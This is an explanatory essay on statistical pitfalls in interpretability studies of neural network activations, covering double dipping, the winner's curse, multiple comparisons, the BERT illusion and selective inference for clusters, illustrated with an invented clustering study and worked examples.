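# Held-out data, random seeds and reproducibility in studies that find patterns in neural network activations

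## How studies find patterns in activations, and where chance enters

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network has learned by examining its outputs and the numbers it computes internally. Much of this work is exploratory. Researchers record these numbers for many inputs, search them for groups or directions that seem meaningful, and report what they find. The search depends on random samples, random starting points and many settings that researchers choose, so a reported pattern can come from the network, from the particular inputs or from the search itself. To tell these apart, researchers can use held-out data (inputs that played no part in finding the pattern), repeated runs with different random seeds, and code that others can run, though each method rules out only some explanations.

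The recordings consist of activations. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position, each layer computes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) called the activation. Researchers usually read it from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the activation after a layer as the sum of the activation before it, the output of attention, and the output of a small network called an MLP. The MLP transforms each position separately, but attention brings in information from other positions, so the activation at the last token of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence.

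### The pipeline, with an invented example

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an open-weight language model, one whose parameters anyone can download, has an internal sign of uncertainty. The researcher draws 2,000 factual questions from a large quiz collection and has the model answer each in a sentence. The researcher then records the activation at one middle layer for the last token of each answer. The result is a table with 2,000 rows and, say, 4,096 columns.

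The researcher can't plot 4,096 dimensions directly, so they first run UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points close together when reducing data to a few dimensions. HDBSCAN, a clustering method, then finds 12 clusters in this projection and labels 600 answers as noise. The researcher reads examples from each cluster. One cluster contains 140 answers, many with phrases such as "I think" or "possibly", and the researcher names it "the model doubts its answer". In the paper, the researcher claims that the model represents doubt about its own answers at this layer.

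Researchers already use pipelines like this. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) recorded activations at 100,000 token positions from 5,000 sentences, ran UMAP and then HDBSCAN on the activations, and had a language model label the clusters. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) averaged activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 into one vector for each of 171 emotion words, grouped the vectors into ten clusters, and had the same model name the clusters.

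### Projections, clusters and learned features

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest way to reduce dimensions. Its first component is the direction along which the activations vary most, i.e. the unit vector w that maximises the variance of w·h over all recorded activations h. Each later component is the direction at right angles to all earlier ones that captures the most remaining variance. In the emotion study, the first two components account for 26 and 15 per cent of the variance, so a two-dimensional plot of them omits 59 per cent. PCA gives the same plot each time for the same data, apart from a possible mirror flip. UMAP can follow curved structure that PCA flattens, but it uses random numbers to build its layout.

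Clustering sorts points into groups without using labels. In k-means, the analyst chooses the number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centres, usually at random, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. It puts every point in a group, even if the data contain no real groups. In HDBSCAN, the analyst sets a minimum cluster size, and the algorithm finds dense regions of points and marks points in sparse regions as noise. The noise can make up most of the data. Specht and colleagues report that a median of about 45 per cent of tokens fell into a cluster, and that the share declined from roughly 65 per cent in early layers to 40 per cent in later ones. A claim about the clusters in those later layers therefore covers fewer than half of the recorded activations.

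Analysts also differ over which space to cluster in. The invented study clusters the UMAP projection, so any distortion in the projection passes into the clusters. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Towards Spectroscopy*. They studied a different kind of vector, which measures how parts of a small language model respond when particular text gets more weight in the model's training data. They found 510 clusters in the original space and used UMAP only for pictures, a role they call "purely illustrative".

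A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation h as a sum of a few "features", which are directions in activation space. An activation can have several features at once, whereas k-means would put it in exactly one group. The SAE's encoder turns h into a longer list z in which almost every entry is zero, and its decoder D rebuilds h from the non-zero entries. In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, averaged over a large body of text. The first term is the reconstruction error, the second penalises the use of many features, and the analyst sets the balance between them with λ. SAE training starts from random weights.

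Clusters and features don't come with names, so researchers usually collect the inputs on which a feature is most active and ask a person or a language model what they share. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) did this for 36,864 features from a single layer, giving the model GPT5-mini the 16 strongest contexts for each. Such a name is a hypothesis, and sometimes a poor one. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that tests a description on 12 new prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched prompts that should not. The first description of one feature was about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. After testing, the system revised the description to say that the feature responded mainly to informal French. The label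 "the model doubts its answer" could be wrong in the same way, since the cluster might only gather answers that contain the words "I think".

### Chance and choice

The 2,000 questions are a sample, and another sample from the same collection would contain different subjects and mistakes, which could change the clusters. The collection itself also limits what a study can find. Specht and colleagues, who used Wikipedia text for their English data, acknowledge that the concepts they found depend on that text.

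Generated text adds a second source of chance. A language model normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it computes, so asking the same question twice can produce different answers and different activations. In the emotion study, the model also wrote the input texts, 1,200 short stories for each emotion. A second run would have produced different stories, although averaging over so many reduces the effect of those differences.

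Numerical noise is much smaller. Computers round their results, so the total of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. The same prompt can therefore give activations that differ in the last digits on another graphics card, or on a server that is handling other requests at the same time.

The analysis software also draws random numbers. UMAP uses them for its layout, k-means for its first centres, and an SAE for its first weights. They come from a pseudorandom generator, whose whole sequence is determined by one starting number, the seed. Specht and colleagues ran UMAP with seed 42. Standard HDBSCAN draws no random numbers, but in their study and in the invented one it clusters the output of UMAP, so changing the UMAP seed can change the clusters too.

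The analyst's decisions are a separate matter from chance, because they need not involve anything random. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged activations from the 50th token of each story onward, took most of their results from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, tried several values of k and showed the clusters for k = 10. These choices are reasonable, but other reasonable values exist. They treat the clustering as a sanity check and rest their main claims on experiments that alter the activations. Sometimes researchers use a first analysis of the data to pick the layer. For example, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) used k-means to locate a "transition layer" and then plotted the PCA projections around it. Specht and colleagues removed some of this freedom by applying one fixed set of UMAP and HDBSCAN settings to every layer and model.

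For the invented study, the two kinds of influence line up as follows.

| Step | What chance affects | What the analyst chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Choose prompts | Which 2,000 questions come out of the collection | The collection, the subjects, the wording |
| Run the model | The sampled words of each answer; rounding in the last digits | The model, the length of answers, how random the sampling is |
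| Record activations | Nothing further | The layer and the token position |
| Project with UMAP | The layout, through the seed | Number of neighbours, number of dimensions |
| Cluster with HDBSCAN | Nothing of its own; it takes over the variation in the projection | Minimum cluster size |
| Read, name and report | Which examples the researcher happens to read | The name, and which of the 12 clusters goes into the paper |

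A researcher can measure the effect of a seed by rerunning the analysis with twenty other seeds. Those runs all use the same layer and minimum cluster size, so their agreement is no evidence that the pattern would also appear with a different layer or minimum cluster size.

### Null hypothesis, p-value and false positive rate

Suppose the researcher supports the name "doubt" by counting wrong answers. The model answered 500 of the 2,000 questions wrongly (25 per cent), compared with 46 of the 140 in the "doubt" cluster (33 per cent).

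The null hypothesis is the assumption that the effect of interest is absent. Here, that means membership in the "doubt" cluster is unrelated to whether an answer is wrong, so we would expect about 35 of the cluster's 140 answers to be wrong. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, given the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation. The researcher can estimate it by randomly shuffling the cluster labels among the 2,000 answers many times and counting the wrong answers in the "doubt" cluster each time. About 2 shuffles in 100 give 46 or more, so p is about 0.02.

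The false positive rate is how often a test reports an effect when there is none. Researchers control it by setting a cut-off in advance, often 0.05, and calling a result significant when the p-value calculated from their data is at or below it. With a cut-off of 0.05, a valid test will give a significant result at most 5 per cent of the time in the long run if the null hypothesis is true. This limit applies to each test separately, so a researcher who tests all 12 clusters at 0.05, when none has any relation to wrong answers, will get up to 0.6 false positives on average.

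People misread p-values very often. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misunderstandings in every group, including statisticians. The calculation of a p-value assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so p = 0.02 cannot be a 2 per cent probability that it is true, though people frequently read it that way. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses a less familiar assumption, that nobody used intermediate results to decide which analyses to present. If the researcher noticed the "doubt" cluster because so many of its answers were wrong, then the same data were used to select the hypothesis and to test it, which is called double dipping, and the 0.02 no longer has its usual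 meaning.

Choosing the right null hypothesis also takes some care. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando scored the first description of each feature against up to four revisions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro writing the descriptions, a revision scored highest for about 79 per cent of 300 features. But if an original and four revisions were all equally good, a revision would score highest 80 per cent of the time by chance, not 50 per cent. The win rate alone is therefore weak evidence that revising helps, and the tests on individual features, such as the French one, are more informative.

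### Repeatability, reproducibility and replication

These three words describe increasingly demanding checks, and fields have used them inconsistently. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) collects competing definitions, including one in which reproducibility requires changes and replicability avoids them. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" in 2020 to match usage in other sciences. Older computing papers may therefore use the two words with their meanings reversed.

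Repeatability means that the same code, data and machine give the same output again. In the invented study, the researcher reruns the script on the saved activations with the same UMAP seed and gets the same 12 clusters, with the same 140 answers in the "doubt" cluster. If the output differs, the cause is usually an unfixed seed or numerical noise. A repeatable result can still be due to chance, since a script can return the same accidental pattern every time.

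Reproducibility means that another team gets the same result from the original data and code. The team downloads the 2,000 questions, the recorded answers, the model and the script, and gets the same 12 clusters on its own computers. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a committee report from the US National Academies, uses the word in this sense and adds that researchers can often expect nearly bit-for-bit agreement. It also notes that many decisions about data selection and parameter settings affect results, and that most scientists do not use the tools that could record these decisions. A second team that has the script but not the rule for choosing questions can reproduce the clusters but cannot judge how they came about.

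Replication means that the claim holds in new data or in a new model. For example, another team might draw 2,000 new questions, or use a different open-weight model, and check whether activations again separate doubtful answers from confident ones. The National Academies' definition requires each study to obtain its own data. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* similarly requires an independent group to get the same result with artifacts it has developed itself, including input datasets.

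A replication can fail for different reasons. If the fresh questions produce no "doubt" cluster, the original one may have been an accident of the first sample. The new questions may also have been so easy that they seldom gave rise to doubt, in which case the failure shows where the claim applies. The National Academies likewise note that some failures to replicate expose errors, while others reveal previously unknown effects or sources of variation.

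## Why the data that suggested a pattern cannot confirm it

If the researcher in the invented study picked out the "doubt" cluster because so many of its answers were wrong, double dipping distorts the cluster's error rate as well as its p-value. The 33 per cent is probably too high, even though the researcher counted correctly, and another 2,000 questions would probably give a lower figure. The same distortion occurs whenever a researcher picks the most striking of many results and measures it in the same data.

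### How selection inflates an effect

Suppose a researcher measures the same kind of effect for many candidates, such as neurons, directions, clusters or layers. Each measurement m_j is the sum of a true effect t_j, which the researcher would measure with unlimited prompts, and noise e_j, which comes from the particular prompts sampled. If the researcher names a candidate before seeing the data, its noise averages zero over repeated samples, so m_j equals t_j on average.

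In a search, the researcher instead takes the candidate with the largest measurement, here called s. A measurement can be large because the true effect is large or because the noise happens to be positive, so choosing the largest favours both. In every sample, the largest measurement is at least as large as the measurement of the candidate with the greatest true effect. Its average is therefore at least max t_j, which in turn can't be smaller than the true effect of whichever candidate won:

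E[m_s] ≥ max t_j ≥ E[t_s]

So the winner's measured effect is too high on average, unless one candidate is so far ahead that it wins every time.

Now the researcher measures s again in fresh data and gets t_s plus new noise. The new noise played no part in the choice of s, so it averages zero and the new measurement is right on average. This holds however complicated or informal the search was. (Comparisons between clusters need more than a plain split, because new points have no cluster labels at first.)

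Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, measured its effect on confidence intervals, the ranges that researchers report around an estimate. In each of 2,000 simulated data sets, they picked the candidate with the largest measurement and put a standard 90 per cent interval around it. When no candidate had a real effect, the interval contained the true value less than 1 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 78 per cent with medium effects and 89 per cent with strong effects, because the best candidate then won almost every time. They quote Breiman, who had already called double dipping "a quiet scandal in the statistical community" in 1992.

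### An example with random labels

A researcher labels each of 100 prompts "yes" or "no" by flipping a coin. For each prompt, the researcher records an activation with 4,096 entries, here called neurons, then looks for the neuron whose value correlates most strongly with the labels, positively or negatively. Because the labels are random, no neuron has any real relation to them.

For a neuron named in advance, the correlation r averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√99, or about 0.10. To find the largest of 4,096 such correlations, assume that the neurons are independent and their values roughly normal. The quantity r√(98/(1 − r²)) then follows a known distribution (Student's t with 98 degrees of freedom), which gives the probability p(c) that one neuron's correlation exceeds c in size. The probability that all 4,096 stay below c is

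(1 − p(c))^4096

This equals one half when p(c) is about 0.00017, which corresponds to c = 0.367. The largest correlation averages about 0.37 and lies between 0.33 and 0.42 nine times out of ten. Real neurons correlate with one another, so they behave like a smaller number of candidates, but the largest correlation falls slowly as that number falls. With 400 independent neurons, it would still be about 0.31.

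If the researcher tests the neuron with the strongest correlation as though they had chosen it in advance, a correlation of 0.37 gives a p-value of about 0.00015, which looks like very strong evidence even though no real relation exists.

The researcher then takes 100 new prompts, labels them with new coin flips and measures only the chosen neuron. Its expected correlation with the labels is 0, with a standard error of about 0.1, so the measured correlation will lie between −0.2 and 0.2 about 95 per cent of the time. This time, a correlation of 0.37 would be surprising.

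Selection also exaggerates real effects. Suppose the labels are meaningful and one of the neurons has a true correlation of 0.2 with them. It will have the highest measured correlation of the 4,096 neurons in only about 4 per cent of searches, and in those searches its measured correlation will average about 0.39. If its correlation on new prompts is then 0.2, the relationship is real but about half as strong as it first appeared.

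### The neuroscience cases

Neuroscientists argued publicly about these problems in 2009. Their data, like recorded activations, contain many measurements from few cases. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in tens of thousands of small cubes of tissue, called voxels, and researchers search for the voxels that respond to a task.

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations, alternating with rest, and asking it what emotion the people were feeling. They then tested 8,064 voxels for a difference between photographs and rest, at a threshold of p < 0.001. Sixteen voxels passed, including a cluster in the brain cavity. About eight would pass by chance on average, and because neighbouring voxels share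 noise, false positives tend to form clumps that look like brain regions. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a threshold of 0.25.

The salmon result came from running many tests without correcting for their number. *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) examined double dipping. Studies in these fields often reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and questionnaire scores. Both measures are noisy, so measurements of the same person on two occasions correlate at about 0.8 for good questionnaires and seldom above 0.7 for fMRI. Even if the underlying quantities were perfectly correlated, the expected correlation between the measurements would be at most √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75.

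Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had calculated their correlations, and 53 replied. In 28 of the articles, the researchers had correlated every voxel with the behavioural score, kept the voxels with high correlations, and used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels. Vul and colleagues then simulated 1,000 experiments with 10 people and 10,000 voxels of pure noise. The same steps produced very high correlations and convincing scatter plots, because with 10 people a voxel needs a correlation above 0.7 to pass the threshold they used (p < 0.01).

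Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were too high but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict thresholds. The two explanations are compatible, because small samples increase the noise and the candidates that pass a strict threshold are mostly those with a lot of noise. Sample size matters just as much for activations. With 10,000 prompts instead of 100, the largest of the 4,096 chance correlations would be only about 0.04.

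In the same year, *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, by Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, showed that splitting the data too late doesn't help. People in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the data to pick voxels that responded differently in any two conditions. They then split the data, training a classifier on the odd-numbered scanning runs and testing it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the judgement task with over 90 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50 per cent, but it did equally well on random numbers.

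Choosing the voxels without the test runs reduced accuracy on random numbers to chance. Accuracy for the task also fell to chance, so that finding had come from the selection. Accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75 per cent but remained significant, so that finding was real but exaggerated.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues also checked 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals had published in 2008. They found that 57 contained at least one analysis with this flaw, and they could not tell whether another 20 did. They did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, because the distortion may often be small and a claim may not depend on the flawed analysis.

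Double dipping can also occur when researchers group units by a measurement and then use that same measurement as the baseline for change. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of researchers who find no overall change in a population of neurons after some manipulation. They then group the neurons by their earlier activity, and the quiet ones seem to have become more active. Noise alone can produce this, because a neuron that was unusually quiet by chance will tend to be closer to its average next time. A researcher who groups a model's features by their activity before fine-tuning, and then compares each group's activity before and after, can make the same mistake.

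Some interpretability researchers have heeded these warnings. *Truth Neurons* (2025), which looks for neurons tied to truthfulness in language models, cites Vul and colleagues and separates neuron selection from the statistical analysis.

### Multiple comparisons, overfitting and data leakage

Testing all 12 clusters in the invented study would cause false positives to build up, which is known as the problem of multiple comparisons. In the journal version of the salmon paper, Bennett and colleagues distinguish this problem, which concerns how many of the selected voxels are false positives, from double dipping, which concerns how much the selection inflates the effect measured in them.

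The simplest remedy for multiple comparisons is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 4,096 neurons, a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.000012, and a neuron's correlation must be at least about 0.42 to pass. Coin flips produce a correlation that large in only about one search in twenty, so the correction controls false positives, but it doesn't make the measured correlation more accurate. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a case with one real effect among many candidates and used the Bonferroni method to widen their 90 per cent intervals. The intervals contained the selected candidate's true value 98 per cent of the time overall, but only 81 per cent of the time when the selected candidate was not the one with the real effect.

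The correction also requires counting the candidates. A researcher who reads through clusters until one seems interesting doesn't know how many other patterns would have seemed interesting too.

When a program does the whole search, the researcher can test a pattern on the discovery data by making the search part of the null hypothesis. In the coin-flip example, they would shuffle the 100 labels, search all 4,096 neurons again, record the largest correlation, and repeat this thousands of times. About half of the recorded values would exceed 0.367, so the original 0.37 would be unremarkable. The shuffling test in the invented study left out the search, because it counted wrong answers only in the cluster the researcher had already chosen. Kriegeskorte and colleagues accept tests that account for the whole search, but point out that they are hard to construct for complex explorations.

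A model overfits when it fits the noise in its data. A linear classifier with 4,096 weights can almost always separate 100 prompts perfectly, whatever their labels, so a perfect score on those prompts is not evidence of a pattern. Choosing a single neuron is a milder form of overfitting, in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. A researcher who overfits is double dipping only if they offer the score on the original 100 prompts as evidence. If they test the classifier on fresh prompts instead, it will get a poor score.

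Data leakage means that information from the test data gets into the fitting or selection, usually by accident. In the experiment with object pictures, the voxel selection had already used the even-numbered runs. Near-identical prompts on both sides of a split can have a similar effect. Leakage can be harder to spot than open double dipping because the paper still describes a held-out set and reports a result from it.

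Testing on new data doesn't rule out every kind of circular argument. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, distinguishes circular analysis of noise from circular analysis of knowledge, in which researchers present a consequence of known facts as a discovery. He estimates that the second kind affected more than 3,000 studies in network neuroscience over a decade. If the "doubt" cluster is just a group of answers that contain "I think", it will probably appear again in new samples. The researcher could check whether membership of the cluster still predicts mistakes among answers that all contain the phrase. Likewise, a pattern that also appears in a network with random weights may replicate without reflecting anything the model learned.

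### Parts of speech: a test on unseen text

In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) selected SAE features on one set of text and tested them on another. They wanted to know whether the features, which they call latents, correspond to parts of speech such as nouns and verbs. They recorded activations of the open-weight model Llama-3-8B on about 14,000 English sentences in which every word was tagged with its part of speech.

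The collection comes split into a training part and a test part. On the training part, the researchers fitted a classifier for each of the 17 tags and ranked the features by their weight in it. For each tag, they kept the fewest top-ranked features needed for at least one to be active on 95 per cent of the words with that tag. Together, the groups contained 498 of the SAE's 131,072 features. The researchers then measured how often each group was active on the test part, without changing the groups or training anything further.

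The groups scored well on unseen words by the measure used to choose them. For most tags, at least one feature from the group was active on 95 per cent or more of these words. This is a lenient test by itself, because a feature that was active on every word would pass it for every tag.

The researchers therefore also calculated how distinctive each group was. For words with a given tag, they divided the activation rate of the matching group by the sum of the rates for all 17 groups. The result is 1 if only the matching group is active and 0.06 if all groups are equally active. The average was 0.27. Since the matching group was active about 95 per cent of the time, three or four groups were active on a typical word. In the held-out text, then, the "noun" features responded reliably to nouns, but also to other words.

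A second test used simple constructed sentences such as "I see the dog". The groups detected 94 per cent of the parts of speech that were present, but only 19 per cent of their detections were correct. Some of the errors came from features that respond to the first token of a sentence, whatever it is. The study covers one layer of one model and one SAE, and Bondielli and colleagues caution that others may give different results.

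### The BERT illusion: a neuron with several meanings

The held-out sentences in that study came from the same collection as the discovery data. An earlier case shows why this matters. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the ten sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, a language model from Google. For neuron 221 in the last layer, they first used questions from the website Quora. The top sentences were about the meaning of songs, so the neuron seemed to respond to song titles. When they used sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples described events and began with a date. When they used sentences from novels, the top examples described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

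The same thing happened with other neurons. Across four data sets, Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. They also had two people look for a pattern in each set of ten sentences, without telling them how the sentences had been chosen. Both found one for 80 per cent of neurons, but also for 82 per cent of randomly chosen directions in activation space. Both found one in 14 per cent of the sets whose sentences were drawn at random.

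Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the data sets, which occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. Sentences close together in this space tend to have similar content. The sentences furthest along almost any direction will therefore resemble one another, in ways that depend on the data set. Some of the patterns may also have been subjective, as the annotators differed greatly in how many they found.

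This problem differs from double dipping because the song-title pattern was probably not an accident of the sample. A held-out split of the Quora questions would probably have shown it again and supported the researchers' first interpretation. They discovered how narrow that interpretation was only by looking at other kinds of text, and they recommend testing interpretations on several data sets.

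*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its findings may avoid the illusion. It studies neurons that promote one particular next token, which should behave more consistently, and the examples that activated each neuron most strongly came from at least two parts of a varied corpus. But it concedes that a neuron's strongest activations could all come from one kind of text. Two sources are also a rather weak safeguard, because neuron 221 seemed to mean something different in each of three sources.

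### Objections

Exact measurement doesn't remove the noise described above, because that noise comes from the choice of prompts. Researchers can read every weight in a neural network and record every activation almost exactly, which they can't do with a brain. Claims about the recorded prompts therefore need no inference. If a neuron has a correlation of 0.37 with the coin flips on 100 prompts, that is a fact about those prompts. But the claim that a neuron tracks uncertainty also covers prompts that nobody has run, so it still has to be inferred.

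The objection does hold when researchers can run every possible input. A small network that adds two whole numbers, each from 0 to 112, has only 12,769 possible inputs, so a correlation calculated over all of them is the true one. The objection also holds for properties that researchers can prove from the weights alone. Neither approach is practical for most claims about language models, so researchers have to rely on a sample.

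Held-out data leave researchers free to explore. The statistician John Tukey defended exploration in 1969 by asking, "How can an undetected criminal be put on trial?" Neufeld and colleagues explain that a researcher with separate test data can search the discovery data as informally as they like, whereas methods that reuse the same data for the test usually require an exact rule for how the pattern was selected.

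Researchers should not go back and forth between exploring and testing on the same data. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes how researchers may alternate between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" statistics for months, until they no longer know which came first. The safest approach is therefore to set the test data aside before exploring. Researchers can still publish patterns they haven't tested, as long as they say so. The effect sizes in such reports tend to be too large. When a proper test is impractical, Kriegeskorte and colleagues suggest marking the affected results in the figures.

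The most practical objection to splitting is that it wastes data. If a neuron's true correlation is 0.2, a test on 100 fresh prompts at the 0.05 level will detect it only about half the time. Kriegeskorte and colleagues reply that the discovery data are used to form a specific hypothesis, which is easier to test than a general one. If a researcher tests 4,096 neurons on 200 prompts and applies the Bonferroni correction, a neuron needs a correlation of about 0.30 to pass. If they instead use 100 of those prompts to choose one neuron, it needs only 0.20 on the other 100, though they may have chosen the wrong neuron.

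New data is often easy to collect for language models. An interpretability researcher can often draw another 300 questions and run the model again, whereas a neuroscientist may need more volunteers and scanner time. With 400 fresh prompts, the test would detect the correlation of 0.2 about 98 per cent of the time.

Splitting the data is harder when the behaviour is rare. If researchers know of only 40 cases in which a model does something unusual, a split leaves 20 for discovery and 20 for testing, and the standard error of a correlation in the test half is about 0.23. Cross-validation makes better use of such data. Researchers divide the cases into, for example, five parts, select the pattern on four and test it on the fifth, then repeat this until they have tested on every part. If they don't repeat the whole selection in each round, the test cases will influence the choice. Neufeld and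 colleagues also review methods that use all the data for both steps and correct for the selection mathematically, but these can give extremely wide intervals when the selected pattern scored only slightly better than the alternatives. Writing variants of the 40 cases would add prompts that aren't independent of the originals.

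## Why a plain split does not validate clusters

New answers don't come with cluster labels, so a researcher who wants to test clusters on them has to assign labels first, usually by finding the clustered answers with the most similar activations. If they then test whether the clusters differ in their average activations, they use the same activations twice, first to sort the new answers and then to compare the groups.

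Gao, Bien and Witten (2022), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, tried a plain split on simulated data that contained no groups. They drew 100 points from a single round normal distribution in two dimensions and divided them into a training set and a test set. They clustered the training set with average linkage, which starts with each point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose points are closest together on average. They then labelled each test point by its three nearest neighbours in the training set, and tested for a difference in means between the clusters using only the test points. Over 2,000 such data sets, the p-values were far too small.

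Skipping the split and testing the clusters on the same data used to find them doesn't help either. Neufeld and colleagues simulated this approach, computing standard 90 per cent confidence intervals for the difference between two clusters. The intervals contained the true difference 91 per cent of the time when the real groups were far apart, but only 37 per cent of the time when there were no real groups.

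### A cut through noise

The problem is easiest to see in one dimension. Suppose each activation is a single number drawn from a standard normal distribution. With k = 2, k-means will put the boundary between its two clusters close to 0. A researcher freezes the boundary at 0 and collects 100 new values, and 50 fall on each side.

The values above 0 will average about √(2/π), or 0.80, and the values below 0 about −0.80. Within each half, the standard deviation is √(1 − 2/π), or 0.60. The t-statistic divides the difference in means by its standard error:

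t = (0.80 + 0.80) / (0.60 × √(1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 13

The p-value is about 10⁻²³, yet the data contain no clusters at all.

In the coin-flip example, fresh data exposed the false pattern because the winning neuron had new noise. Here, the difference of 1.6 reappears in every new sample, because values above a boundary always average more than values below it. It would reappear even if the researcher had chosen the boundary before collecting any data.

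Testing a different neuron from the one that set the boundary helps only if the two are unrelated. If their correlation is 0.5, the second neuron's means on the two sides of the boundary will differ by about 0.80, and its t-statistic will be about 4.4.

In the invented study, the researcher might freeze the UMAP projection and the cluster boundaries, assign 2,000 new answers to the 12 clusters, and find that the "doubt" answers differ from the rest on thousands of neurons. That would also happen if HDBSCAN had divided one continuous cloud into clusters. Training a classifier to recognise the clusters has the same weakness. Labelling 98 per cent of new answers correctly would show that the sorting rule is easy to imitate, which is equally true of a cut at 0.

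### Selective inference

Selective inference is a family of methods that correct a test for the way the researcher chose the hypothesis. Gao and colleagues use it to test clusters without splitting the data. Write x̄₁ and x̄₂ for the average positions of the two clusters in the observed data, and X̄₁ and X̄₂ for the averages of the same points in a new data set X, drawn under the null hypothesis that the two clusters have equal true means. The selective p-value is

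p = P( ‖X̄₁ − X̄₂‖ ≥ ‖x̄₁ − x̄₂‖, given that the algorithm finds these two clusters in X )

An ordinary p-value compares the observed distance between the two clusters with the distances in all the data sets that noise could produce. The selective p-value uses only the data sets in which the algorithm would have found the same two clusters, and in those the clusters are always some distance apart.

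To make the calculation manageable, Gao and colleagues also hold fixed the shape of each cluster, the direction from one to the other, and the position of every other point, so only the distance between the two clusters can change. They then move the clusters together and apart to find the distances at which the algorithm would still return both. If the noise is normal, with the same known variance σ² in every direction, the distance follows a scaled chi distribution, which they restrict to those distances.

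In two dimensions and without selection, the probability of a distance greater than d is e^(−d²/2c²), where c² = σ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) and n₁ and n₂ are the cluster sizes. Suppose clusters of 20 and 30 points lie 1.7 apart, with σ = 1. The ordinary p-value is then about 0.00000003. Suppose also that the algorithm would have returned these clusters only at distances of 1.6 or more. The selective p-value is the probability of exceeding 1.7 divided by the probability of exceeding 1.6. This is 0.14, so most of the apparent evidence came from the algorithm selecting separated groups.

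In practice, the researcher doesn't know the variance and has to estimate it. The spread within the clusters gives too low an estimate, because algorithms such as k-means make clusters as compact as they can. Chen and Gao (2026), in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*, tried this estimate in an existing selective test for k-means. At a threshold of 0.05, the test gave a false positive in 16 per cent of cases where no difference existed. The spread of the whole data set gives too high an estimate when there are real groups, because it includes the distances between them. With that estimate, the test detected 18 per cent of real differences in one setting, compared with 78 per cent with the true variance.

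Chen and Gao's own test compares the real data with random rearrangements of it, without estimating the variance. A program rotates the tested points in small random steps and leaves the other points fixed. The rotations preserve the tested points' overall average and covariance (how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together). After each step the program reruns the clustering, and it keeps the new arrangement only if it finds the same two clusters. The p-value is roughly the share of arrangements in which the clusters are at least as well separated as in the real data. In the same setting, this test detected 99 per cent of real differences and gave false positives in 5.7 per cent of 900 cases.

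Chen and Gao also tried the new test on vectors from a neural network. A text-embedding model had turned patients' reviews of medicines into vectors of 384 numbers, which they reduced to 20 principal components. They took 100 reviews each of drugs for depression, birth control and acne, and k-means with k = 3 recovered the three groups almost perfectly. The new test found a difference between every pair of clusters, with p-values of 0.005 or less. They then ran k-means with k = 2 on 75 negative reviews of birth control alone. An ordinary test for a difference between the two clusters gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹³, while the new test gave 0.14.

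Applying this to the "doubt" cluster would be difficult. The two tested clusters must together contain at least two more points than there are dimensions. Comparing the 140 "doubt" answers with a cluster of 200 would allow at most 338 dimensions, so the researcher would first have to reduce the 4,096 columns. They would also have to test every pair of clusters or name one pair in advance, because choosing the pair that looks most separated would require a further correction.

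The test is also hard to use with UMAP and HDBSCAN. It allows any procedure that always gives the same output for the same data, so UMAP with a fixed seed could qualify. But Chen and Gao reran the clustering 10,000 times for each p-value, and a rearranged version of the data counts only if the algorithm returns exactly the same two clusters. With UMAP and HDBSCAN, a slight change in the data would often move a few answers into another cluster or into the noise. The program would discard nearly every rearrangement, so the test would be valid but have almost no power. Running k-means on 20 principal components would be more practical, but the researcher would then be testing different clusters.

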